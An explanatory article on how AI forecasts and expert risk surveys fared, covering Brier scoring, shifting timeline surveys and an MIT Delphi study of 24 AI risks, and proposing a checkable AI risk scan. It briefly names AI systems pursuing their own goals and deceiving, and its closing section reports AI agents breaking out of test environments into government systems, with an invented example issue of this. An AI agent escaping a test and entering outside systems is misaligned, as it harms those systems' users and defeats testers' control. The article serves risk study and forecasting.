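In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils, and so reached the gold-medal standard (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI reaching gold by then at about one in 43, and the experts at about one in 12.

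The benchmark forecasts were better than the percentages suggest. A test score can take many values, so each percentage is best read as the probability forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, these percentages would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY is therefore not an error, and their other two benchmark forecasts were only somewhat too low. The superforecasters were clearly too cautious.

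The experts may have done better on AI partly because specialists expect fast progress in their own fields. That expectation made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue.

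### Calibration and the Brier score

If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events they put at 20% will happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. The Brier score, by contrast, can be worked out for a single one:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

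On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the experts scored (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. A forecast of 50% would have done much better, scoring 0.25. If no AI had won gold by 2025, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, both almost perfect.

One very poor score doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, because unlikely things sometimes happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gave each of 38 unrelated events a 2.3% chance, at least one would occur about 59% of the time. Evaluators therefore average scores over many questions.

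The Brier score also differs little between small probabilities. The experts thought a gold medal was 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did, yet their score was only about an eighth lower. This is a drawback for work on catastrophic risk, where the main disagreement is often between two small probabilities.

### How researchers' dates moved between surveys

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who have published at leading AI conferences when machines will reach certain milestones. The broadest is "high-level machine intelligence", reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three years, each paired with the probability that the milestone will be reached by then. The organisers fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves and read off the year in which the average reaches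 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, note that the last round followed an eventful year that included the launch of ChatGPT.

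The respondents were mostly different people each time, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that only 45 of those who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey that included some of the 2016 respondents. Their forecast date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

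The wording of the question mattered even more than the year of the survey. In 2023, respondents who named a year for each probability put the milestone 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. The organisers average the two versions, so their combined date of 2047 conceals a 17-year gap produced by the wording. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like much the same question, and the answer was 2116. The shift since 2022 was probably still real, because even the 34-year estimate was sooner than the previous survey's combined date.

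The narrower milestones are easier to check. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. The largest known error concerns mathematics. The 2023 respondents thought AI would take 27 years to be able to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. The next survey, in December 2024, put the date at about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, less than two years later, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems.

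Other milestones are still in dispute. In the discussion under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, people disagreed about whether AI had won at the video game StarCraft, since DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players but not the champions. In the 2023 survey, a task counts as "feasible" if a leading laboratory could manage it within a year of choosing to try. A milestone can therefore be reached even if no one has done the task, so the evaluator has to guess what a laboratory could have done.

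### A panel that answers every month

In its newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asks largely the same people new questions each month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first rounds, which drew on 339 experts. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part.

The panel also underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics, though by less than the survey respondents did. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* puts the figure for 2030 at 20%. OpenAI published its solution about a year after the survey, but mathematicians may need several years to validate it, so neither forecast has resolved yet.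 If the solution stands, the Brier scores will be 0.64 for the 2030 forecast and 0.16 for the 2040 forecast.

Events have already effectively settled several questions about the end of 2026. Todd, a panel member, forecast that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

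In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of software tasks, as measured by METR, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Most of the progress the panel had expected over about eight months therefore happened within three weeks.

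The institute first reported that the panel's experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, and this result was widely repeated. The critique *A major flaw* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked what share of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its wording, but no Brier score for rapid progress can be calculated from those answers because they are not probabilities of it.

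### Capability, adoption and harm

People often say that experts underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how soon it will matter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* allows a direct comparison, using a survey whose questions closed at the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were volunteers, most of them fairly new to the field. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

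| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
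| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted capability well, with errors in both directions, but revenue was nearly twice what they expected. This was partly because the starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was still too low.

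The monthly panel underestimated AI's capabilities, and on two measures it also underestimated commercial use. Todd reports that most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July.

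The errors did not all run in the same direction. The volunteers expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Prominent individuals have often been too optimistic about adoption. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known public predictions by September 2026, and four had failed, including the claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. However, it collects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than a panel's median.

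Some people who follow AI closely were less cautious than the panels and overestimated how fast capabilities would advance. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%.

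Forecasts about harm have barely been tested. The closest test in the volunteers' survey was whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. The forecasters underestimated how much a model could help a novice with biology. But these ratings measure what a model could help someone do, rather than harm that has occurred, and a company can change the scale. OpenAI did so when it dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the question about it resolved.

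The monthly panel's questions about actual harm, from May and June 2026, have not yet resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The forecast of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 can be checked sooner. The median expert put those losses at $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

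The same round shows how much a forecast's resolution can depend on the question's wording. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The question stayed open because it covered only initial releases and Anthropic had already released both models, although many readers would say that the event it described had just happened.

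### How much a few resolved questions can show

The misses on mathematics are not independent. A better method of training models raises scores on MATH, FrontierMath and the Olympiad together, so a forecaster who failed to foresee the method will be wrong about all of them. A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that n equally correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

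Here r is the correlation between the errors on any two questions. If r were 0.7, the tournament's four AI outcomes would provide as much information as 1.3 independent ones. The four outcomes are good evidence that the superforecasters misjudged language model progress between 2022 and 2025, but weak evidence of a general tendency to underestimate AI. An analysis on the website of the funder Open Philanthropy found no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate AI progress in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus.

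Early results are also biased towards the view that AI moves faster than expected. The tournament asked in which year AI would first win Olympiad gold, and such a question can resolve early only if the event happens early. If progress had been slow, the question would still be open and would not be counted as a success for the sceptics. The Millennium Prize forecasts have the same bias. Questions about a score on a fixed date, such as those in the 2025 survey, don't have it, and the errors there were smaller and more mixed.

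Luck greatly affects forecasters' scores even when the questions are unrelated. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that, over 50 questions, a forecaster with a good deal of random error would beat a perfect one 24% of the time. The tournament's 38 questions were enough to show that its participants were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but not whether experts or superforecasters were more accurate.

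The resolved questions are even weaker evidence about whose view of catastrophe to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Waiting for the catastrophe questions to resolve may not help much. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, a forecaster who said 1% will score 0.0001 and one who said 0.1% will score 0.000001. That difference is far too small to offset one bad forecast about a mathematics contest.

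## Reading the 2025 Delphi study of 24 AI risks

In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked a large panel of experts how likely 24 AI risks were to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in June 2026. Its best-known finding is that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such harm. This is easy to misread, because "catastrophic" covers very different harms and the 24 risks overlap.

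### Who took part

The panel had 272 members from 37 countries. The researchers recruited members by emailing people in their own database, asking participants to nominate colleagues, approaching others through professional networks and publishing a self-nomination form. Members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI risk and governance.

The response rate is known only for the first two routes. The researchers invited 826 people through them, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. If nobody else joined by those routes, the other 109 members came through the form or professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried about AI than other experts.

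The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) finished all of them. Of the 211 who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa. Nine members worked for leading AI companies.

Members rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, roughly eight each, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Specialists know more about their subject, but they may also be more alarmed by it.

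### What the experts had to estimate

The 24 risks were the categories in the AI Risk Repository, an MIT database that then held 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. They included discrimination, fraud, unemployment, weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The scale covered ten areas, three of which appear here:

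| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
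| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it at the highest level it reached in any area, according to the online charts of MIT FutureTech, the MIT group that led the study. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic without causing any deaths.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how the researchers turned each set of answers into a single score:

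expected severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

Here p₁ is the probability of negligible harm, and so on up to p₅ for catastrophic harm. If an expert gave the five levels 10%, 10%, 30%, 30% and 20%, the score would be 3.4. Very different sets of probabilities can give the same score. A risk certain to do substantial harm scores 3, and so does one with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophic harm.

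Each expert answered for two scenarios. "Business as usual" meant organisations and governments would continue their existing practices without adding AI-specific safeguards. "Pragmatic mitigations" meant they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers kept both descriptions short and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The researchers chose a five-year period because it was short enough for experts to use current trends but long enough for AI to change sharply.

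### The results

The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Raters | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
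|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% |

With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed above 5%, though this finding is more reliable for 23 of them. The researchers left the other risk, the welfare of AI systems, off their main charts because the scale had no column for harm to AI and many experts found the question hard to interpret.

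The order of the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe also gives a different list. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports a 17% chance for environmental harm under business as usual. AI pursuing its own goals was at about the same level, and both were well above false information. The count of 18 is also uncertain, because the interval for false information extends below 10%, and Saeri and colleagues say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across that threshold.

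### A million deaths or $100 billion

US government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. At $10 million per death, a $100 billion loss equals 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the death toll in the same row of the scale. The 21.5% could therefore be mostly a judgement about either mass death or financial loss.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". That wording leaves out the financial alternative. The probability of a million deaths alone must be lower than one in five unless every expert ignored the other nine areas.

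Some panellists thought AI had already passed the financial threshold. Their comments put the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks and from AI scams above $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. These panellists were adding up many separate losses, but others may have pictured one enormous event, and the question did not specify which to count.

That difference alone could produce the published averages. Suppose 13 of the 84 people who rated weapons and cyberattacks were certain that losses would pass $100 billion, and the other 71 each put the chance of catastrophe at 6.5%. The mean would be the published 21%, although nobody would have given an answer close to it.

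The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion. After a trial with six experts, they raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion each year, but they did not extend the level below to cover the difference. One panellist asked which level to choose for a loss in between, and anyone expecting a loss of $50 billion had to round up or down.

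The scale counts losses without subtracting gains. The same panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the harm would count as catastrophic even in a flourishing society.

Critics have published little about the study so far, but one reader questioned how much AI adds to existing dangers. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on a forum, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk, not just AI. Grilo suggested that if they hardly changed, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that already existed. The question is fair for inequality and environmental damage, which had many causes before AI, but it applies less to dangerous capabilities, which the study defines as belonging to AI systems.

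### Belief and measured risk

In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues write that the averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They chose panelists who specialize in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and they accept that the panel may be less well calibrated as a result. Experts have misjudged AI in both directions on questions that have since resolved, so there is no simple correction for the averages.

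The study's publicity is worded less carefully. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that 18 of the risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%, and that this level would be intolerable under most risk-governance frameworks. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, announced that AI risks were "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The paper also compares the risks with such thresholds, citing American guidelines for dams. Dam engineers use judgement too, but they can check it against flood records, measurements and past failures.

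Saeri and colleagues also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That allows a tenfold difference, so one estimate could be 20% and the other 2%. A 2% chance of a million deaths within five years would still justify strong precautions, but the case for them is weaker if the 2% refers to $100 billion lost gradually to fraud.

The researchers tested for consensus in the panel's ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, but not in its ratings of severity. They report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and those probability estimates are the part of the results that people quote.

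### How far opinions moved

The paper gives no figures for how far the ratings moved between rounds, but its data are online, so someone else could calculate them.

In the published comments, some experts raised their ratings, some lowered them, and others explained why they were keeping their original ones. After reading other people's reasons, one expert changed education's rating from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to risks from interacting AI agents. Another rated AI developers as more vulnerable to false information than before, mainly because of possible lawsuits and fines.

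Even a full set of figures would be hard to interpret. To save effort, the researchers pre-filled the later questionnaires with each person's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave those answers unchanged. A stable average might therefore mean that participants held firm opinions or that they were tired.

Between rounds, panellists saw charts of the ratings, along with one another's comments and AI-written summaries of them. One panellist mistakenly wrote that the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 index had roughly quadrupled in five years to 38%. The share was already more than a quarter in 2020. PPC Land repeated the claim as a "striking empirical observation".

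### Why the probabilities cannot be added up

Adding 10% for each of 18 risks gives 180%, which is impossible as a probability. If the 18 were independent, meaning that a catastrophe from one told us nothing about the others, the correct calculation would be:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The 0.9 is the chance that one risk does not cause a catastrophe, and raising it to the 18th power gives the chance that none of the 18 does. Using the higher published figures for eight of the risks increases the chance of at least one catastrophe to about 92%.

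At the other extreme, the risks might overlap completely, so that any catastrophe from a lower-rated risk also counted as one from dangerous capabilities. The total probability of catastrophe would then be about 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. The ratings are therefore compatible with a catastrophe by 2030 being anywhere from unlikely to almost certain.

A shared cause can keep the chance of at least one catastrophe low even if the risks don't overlap completely. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that AI development goes badly wrong. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, none of them causes one. Each risk then has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most 25%.

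The risks overlap. If criminals used AI to make and release a dangerous virus, the deaths could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If a company had rushed out the model and regulators had failed to stop it, the same deaths could also count under competitive dynamics and governance failure. The list mixes causes with their effects, and one panellist put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40% because it leads directly to other harms.

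Saeri and colleagues write in the study's supplement that the categories were meant to be mutually exclusive, but they accept in a footnote to the main paper that some overlap in practice. They also warn that catastrophes are probably correlated and that they did not estimate the chance of at least one occurring.

This doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent, because few people rated all 18 risks, but it does mean that "18 of 24" isn't a count of separate dangers. Listing cyberattacks and weapons as two risks could change the count to 19 of 25 without any increase in actual danger.

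### What a fixed list can and cannot find

A fixed list makes comparison easier because every expert who rates a risk sees the same definition. But the panel could not add categories to the list. Even on the question about top concerns, which all 272 experts could answer, they could only choose up to three of the 24 listed risks.

A list this broad rarely misses a harm completely, because almost any new one fits somewhere. Its categories would cover the models that got into real organisations' systems in 2026, but nothing in them indicated that this would happen while companies were testing the models. Sexual images made without consent, which earlier expert lists mostly overlooked, appear as one example under fraud and scams. They share a single rating with plagiarism and financial theft, so the panel could not say that one of these harms was growing faster or doing more damage than the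 others.

The panellists' comments contain more specific warnings. One described open-source software projects struggling with false bug reports written by AI. Another worried that an AI agent controlling someone's phone could impersonate them without their knowledge, making it hard for banks and governments to know whom they were dealing with. In a horizon scan, the panel could have investigated and scored either warning as a separate issue, but in this study they only helped to explain ratings of much broader risks.

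Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth on the top-concern question but only twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have cared about things the severity scale didn't capture, or that risks outside their own field were more prominent in their minds.

### What could be scored in 2030

The horizon ends in September 2030, but the answers will not all be checkable then.

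| Judgement | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million deaths | Death records, investigations | Deciding AI's part in a war or epidemic |
| Power failures across several countries | Grid operators' reports | Showing that AI caused them |
| $100 billion lost to fraud or cyberattacks | Police and insurance figures | Whether to add up separate losses |
| Breakdown of truth and trust | No agreed measure | No clear threshold |
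| Which industries are most vulnerable | Incidents and losses by industry | Some industries report more than others |
| Who is responsible for reducing a risk | None | Partly a question of values |

The industry ratings are among the more promising ones to test. The panel judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable industries, and hotels, restaurants and farming to be much less vulnerable. An evaluator could check this by comparing losses across those industries without waiting for a catastrophe, though military incidents are likely to stay secret.

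The catastrophe estimates are also hard to score because each applies only if its scenario, business as usual or pragmatic mitigation, comes true. PPC Land reports that the European Union agreed in May 2026 to delay its rules for high-risk AI until 2027, while its rules for general-purpose models had already taken effect. People could reasonably disagree about which scenario that fits. An evaluator would have to score both sets of estimates and could not determine which set the panel should be judged on.

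If no catastrophe has happened by the deadline, how much that counts against the panel will also depend on how far the risks overlap. With 18 independent risks at 10% each, the chance of five years without a catastrophe would have been only 15%, so that outcome would be fairly strong evidence against the panel's estimates. With complete overlap, the chance would have been 78.5%, and the same outcome would be almost no evidence about the panel's accuracy.

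## Running an AI risk scan whose accuracy can be checked

The organisers of a new scan can avoid most of these scoring problems by settling dates, thresholds and overlaps before anyone votes. They can keep the best-supported parts of the conservation scan, such as private scoring and discussion of the evidence, and add what a later evaluator would need to check the results. This costs more, because somebody has to write precise questions and pay judges.

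### Scope, panel and open call

The organisers should begin with a decision somebody has to make, such as which AI incidents companies must report to a regulator. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends involving decision-makers in writing forecasting questions. Decision-makers should help choose what the scan covers but should not vote on the issues, because a department may favour problems it already has plans for.

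The next step is to write down the scope. For health scans, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues suggest defining the time horizon, the type of innovation, the population, the sources of information and the organisations with an interest in the results. For an AI scan, the organisers should also specify whether it covers accidents as well as deliberate misuse, and harm to individuals as well as to whole societies. The 2018 report on malicious use excluded accidents, and the 2020 crime ranking gave little weight to crimes that harm one victim at a time. The organisers should publish the scope and the scoring rules before they ask for issues, and log any later changes.

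A panel of about 25 is large enough to produce a fairly stable average. At least a third of its members should come from outside AI and computer security, such as people who support victims of sexual abuse, treat mental illness, investigate fraud or run hospitals. They are most likely to have noticed the harms that earlier lists left out.

The organisers should also publish how they chose the panel. Garnett, Lickorish and colleagues (2016), in *Integrating horizon scanning and strategic risk prioritisation*, describe a three-year scanning programme led by Britain's environment department, Defra, with over 250 participants. In their experience, adding experts did not make the findings more certain, and complaints about biased or unrepresentative panels sometimes discredited the results.

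An open call matters because the panel can only vote on issues that someone has submitted. People outside the panel supplied a third of the 2026 conservation list. Two members can also act as devil's advocates and submit more speculative issues, as in the 2020 bioengineering scan, although the evidence that this helps is weak.

### Wording and scoring

Predictions are hard to check when nobody insists on precise wording. LabDerIA, a Mexican research group on AI and law, split 65 expert predictions for 2025 from *The National Law Review* into 141 separate claims and tried to check each one. According to its *Predictions Ranking Methodology*, the predictions had no probabilities, exact deadlines or agreed criteria, and many were so vague that they could hardly fail.

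For its own forecasting contest, the group asks five questions about each prediction:

- Does it have a yes-or-no answer?
- Does it name the person or organisation involved?
- Does it include a date?
- Is there a public source that would settle it?
- Would an informed observer be genuinely unsure of the answer?

LabDerIA accepts a prediction that passes three of these five tests, so one with no date and no public source could qualify. A risk scan should require all five. The Brier score is calculated only from the stated probability and the judges' verdict, so it does not penalise vagueness, although the group writes that it does. A vague prediction that lenient judges mark as true scores the same as a precise one marked true with the same probability.

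A precise question can miss the development it was meant to track. Japanese graders, for example, marked a forecast of worldwide digital connections as unrealized because it had specified the ISDN standard. Where possible, each issue should therefore have two questions, one about an early stage and one about serious harm.

After the workshop discussion, each member should privately give separate answers for novelty, probability and impact. The Defra programme already scored likelihood and impact separately and put each issue in a time band of one to three years, three to ten years, or longer. To judge novelty, the organisers should ask both the panel and a dozen of the intended readers whether they have heard of the issue.

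The probability should reflect what the member actually expects, including what governments and companies are likely to do. A forecast that assumes no new safeguards is useful for testing policies, but nobody can score it once safeguards arrive. Members also need to be able to enter 1% or 0.1%. LabDerIA's contest accepts only probabilities from 5% to 95%, in five-point steps, which is reasonable for next year's court decisions but too coarse for rare disasters.

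To rate impact, members should separately estimate deaths, the number of people seriously harmed and financial losses, because a single "catastrophic" level could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

### Places for unlikely and neglected issues

No single formula can combine probability and impact fairly. Multiplying five-point scores for likelihood and impact, as the British species panel did, can give a higher rank to an event with far fewer expected deaths. An event with a 1% chance of killing a million people might score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, for a total of 5, while one with an 80% chance of killing 100 people might score 4 and 3, for a total of 12. The expected deaths are 10,000 and 80. Ranking by expected deaths creates the opposite problem, because a panel member could push almost any issue to the top by imagining that it might kill everyone.

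A simple solution is to divide the final list in advance. Of 15 places, ten could go to new issues with at least a 10% chance of happening by the deadline. Three could go to issues below 10% that might kill at least 1,000 people, which would make room for subjects like the unnatural chemistry that the 2017 bioengineering panel excluded as too improbable. The last two could go to dangers that most readers already know about but nobody is dealing with. These would need evidence of neglect, such as that no public body has both a duty to act and a budget. If nothing qualifies, the place should stay empty. The conservation scan reserves no such places, so a well-known issue that its panel restores still has to compete with novel ones.

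An evaluator should score the three groups separately. If the ten likelier issues have an average probability of 40%, about four of them should happen. If three unlikely issues have a probability of 3% each, there is a 91% chance that none of them will happen, so the evaluator would learn almost nothing about the panel from that result.

### Rejected issues and outside judges

The organisers should publish the whole long list with its scores, so that an evaluator can compare the chosen issues with the rejected ones and see at which stage a missed development was cut. Writing precise questions for every submission would take a lot of work, so the organisers could write them only for the 35 or so issues that reach the workshop and for ten drawn at random from those cut earlier.

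Some entries may be unsafe to publish because a detailed description of an attack could help someone carry it out. The conservation organisers dropped one 2026 issue over ethical concerns, and an AI panel will probably face this problem more often. The panel could deposit sensitive entries with a trusted institution, then publish how many there are and the date when evaluators may open them.

Old lists are also useful for later scans. Garnett and colleagues explain that the Defra programme stored issues its experts judged implausible and reconsidered them as new evidence appeared. In January 2013, it published an issue about the growing electricity demand of data centres, which the scan put at about 30 million kilowatts worldwide. Anyone starting an AI scan today would benefit from reading what experts wrote about that problem before the AI boom.

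Before publication, the organisers should appoint two judges who were not on the panel, and a third to settle disagreements. LabDerIA uses the same arrangement to decide whether predictions are precise enough. The judges should receive published and rejected issues in one shuffled list, without scores. The organisers should set aside the judges' fees at the start, in case the client later loses interest.

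### How often to repeat the scan

A yearly scan is probably too slow on its own. The first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, and its leaders published an interim update before the next edition. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not keep up with the field. Slow publication adds to the delay. Saeri and colleagues finished questioning their panel in November 2025 and published in June 2026, when the forecasts were already seven months old.

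A reasonable compromise is a full scan every year and a short update six months later. In the update, members could revise their probabilities and add up to five issues, but the judges would still score the original probabilities as well as the revised ones. The full scan could fit into 16 weeks:

| Weeks | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Publish the rules and open the call |
| 3–6 | Collect issues and merge duplicates |
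| 7–8 | First private scoring, then cut to about 35 issues |
| 9–11 | Members investigate issues they did not propose; organisers draft the questions |
| 12 | Workshop and second private scoring |
| 13–16 | Check the wording and publish the list, records and long list |

Most questions should have a deadline of about two years, so the organisers learn something before the technology has changed completely. But short deadlines favour dangers that are already close, as the British species list showed, so at least a few questions in each scan should run for five years.

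### One complete issue record

The example below concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Its estimates and survey of managers are all invented, but its starting point is real. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems.

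| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, an AI agent will interrupt an essential service while its developer or an outside evaluator is testing it. |
| Mechanism | Testers connect the agent to the internet, deliberately or by mistake. The agent treats a real network as part of the test, finds a way in, and changes or overloads a system that a hospital, utility or bank relies on. |
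| Indicator and threshold | At least 10,000 people lose electricity, water, emergency care, phone service or electronic payments for at least four hours. A regulator, court, government agency or the developer publicly attributes the failure to the agent. |
| Early indicator | During 2027, companies or officials disclose that agents under test entered the systems of at least ten outside organisations. |
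| Probability | 5% for the claim; 50% for the early indicator |
| Impact if it happens | Median estimates: two deaths, $50 million in losses, 200 people seriously harmed |
| Novelty | Familiar to AI safety researchers, but only 4 of 12 hospital and utility managers had heard of it |
| Averted if | Agents under test kept entering outside systems after January 2027, and records show that a specific action, such as an enforced ban on live internet access during tests, stopped them before they interrupted a service. |
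| Who would act | Developers: keep tests offline unless a named manager approves access. The government department responsible for AI: require companies to report such incidents within days. |
| Judging | Two outside judges decide on 30 June 2029. If the evidence conflicts, they record "unclear" and report the scan's results both ways. |

At a probability of 5%, this issue would not qualify for one of the ten places for more likely issues. With only two expected deaths, it would probably also fail the test for severe issues. The panel could publish it only by restating the claim, for instance by making the early indicator the main question. Discovering this before publication is better than leaving readers unsure whether the panel meant a break-in or a blackout.

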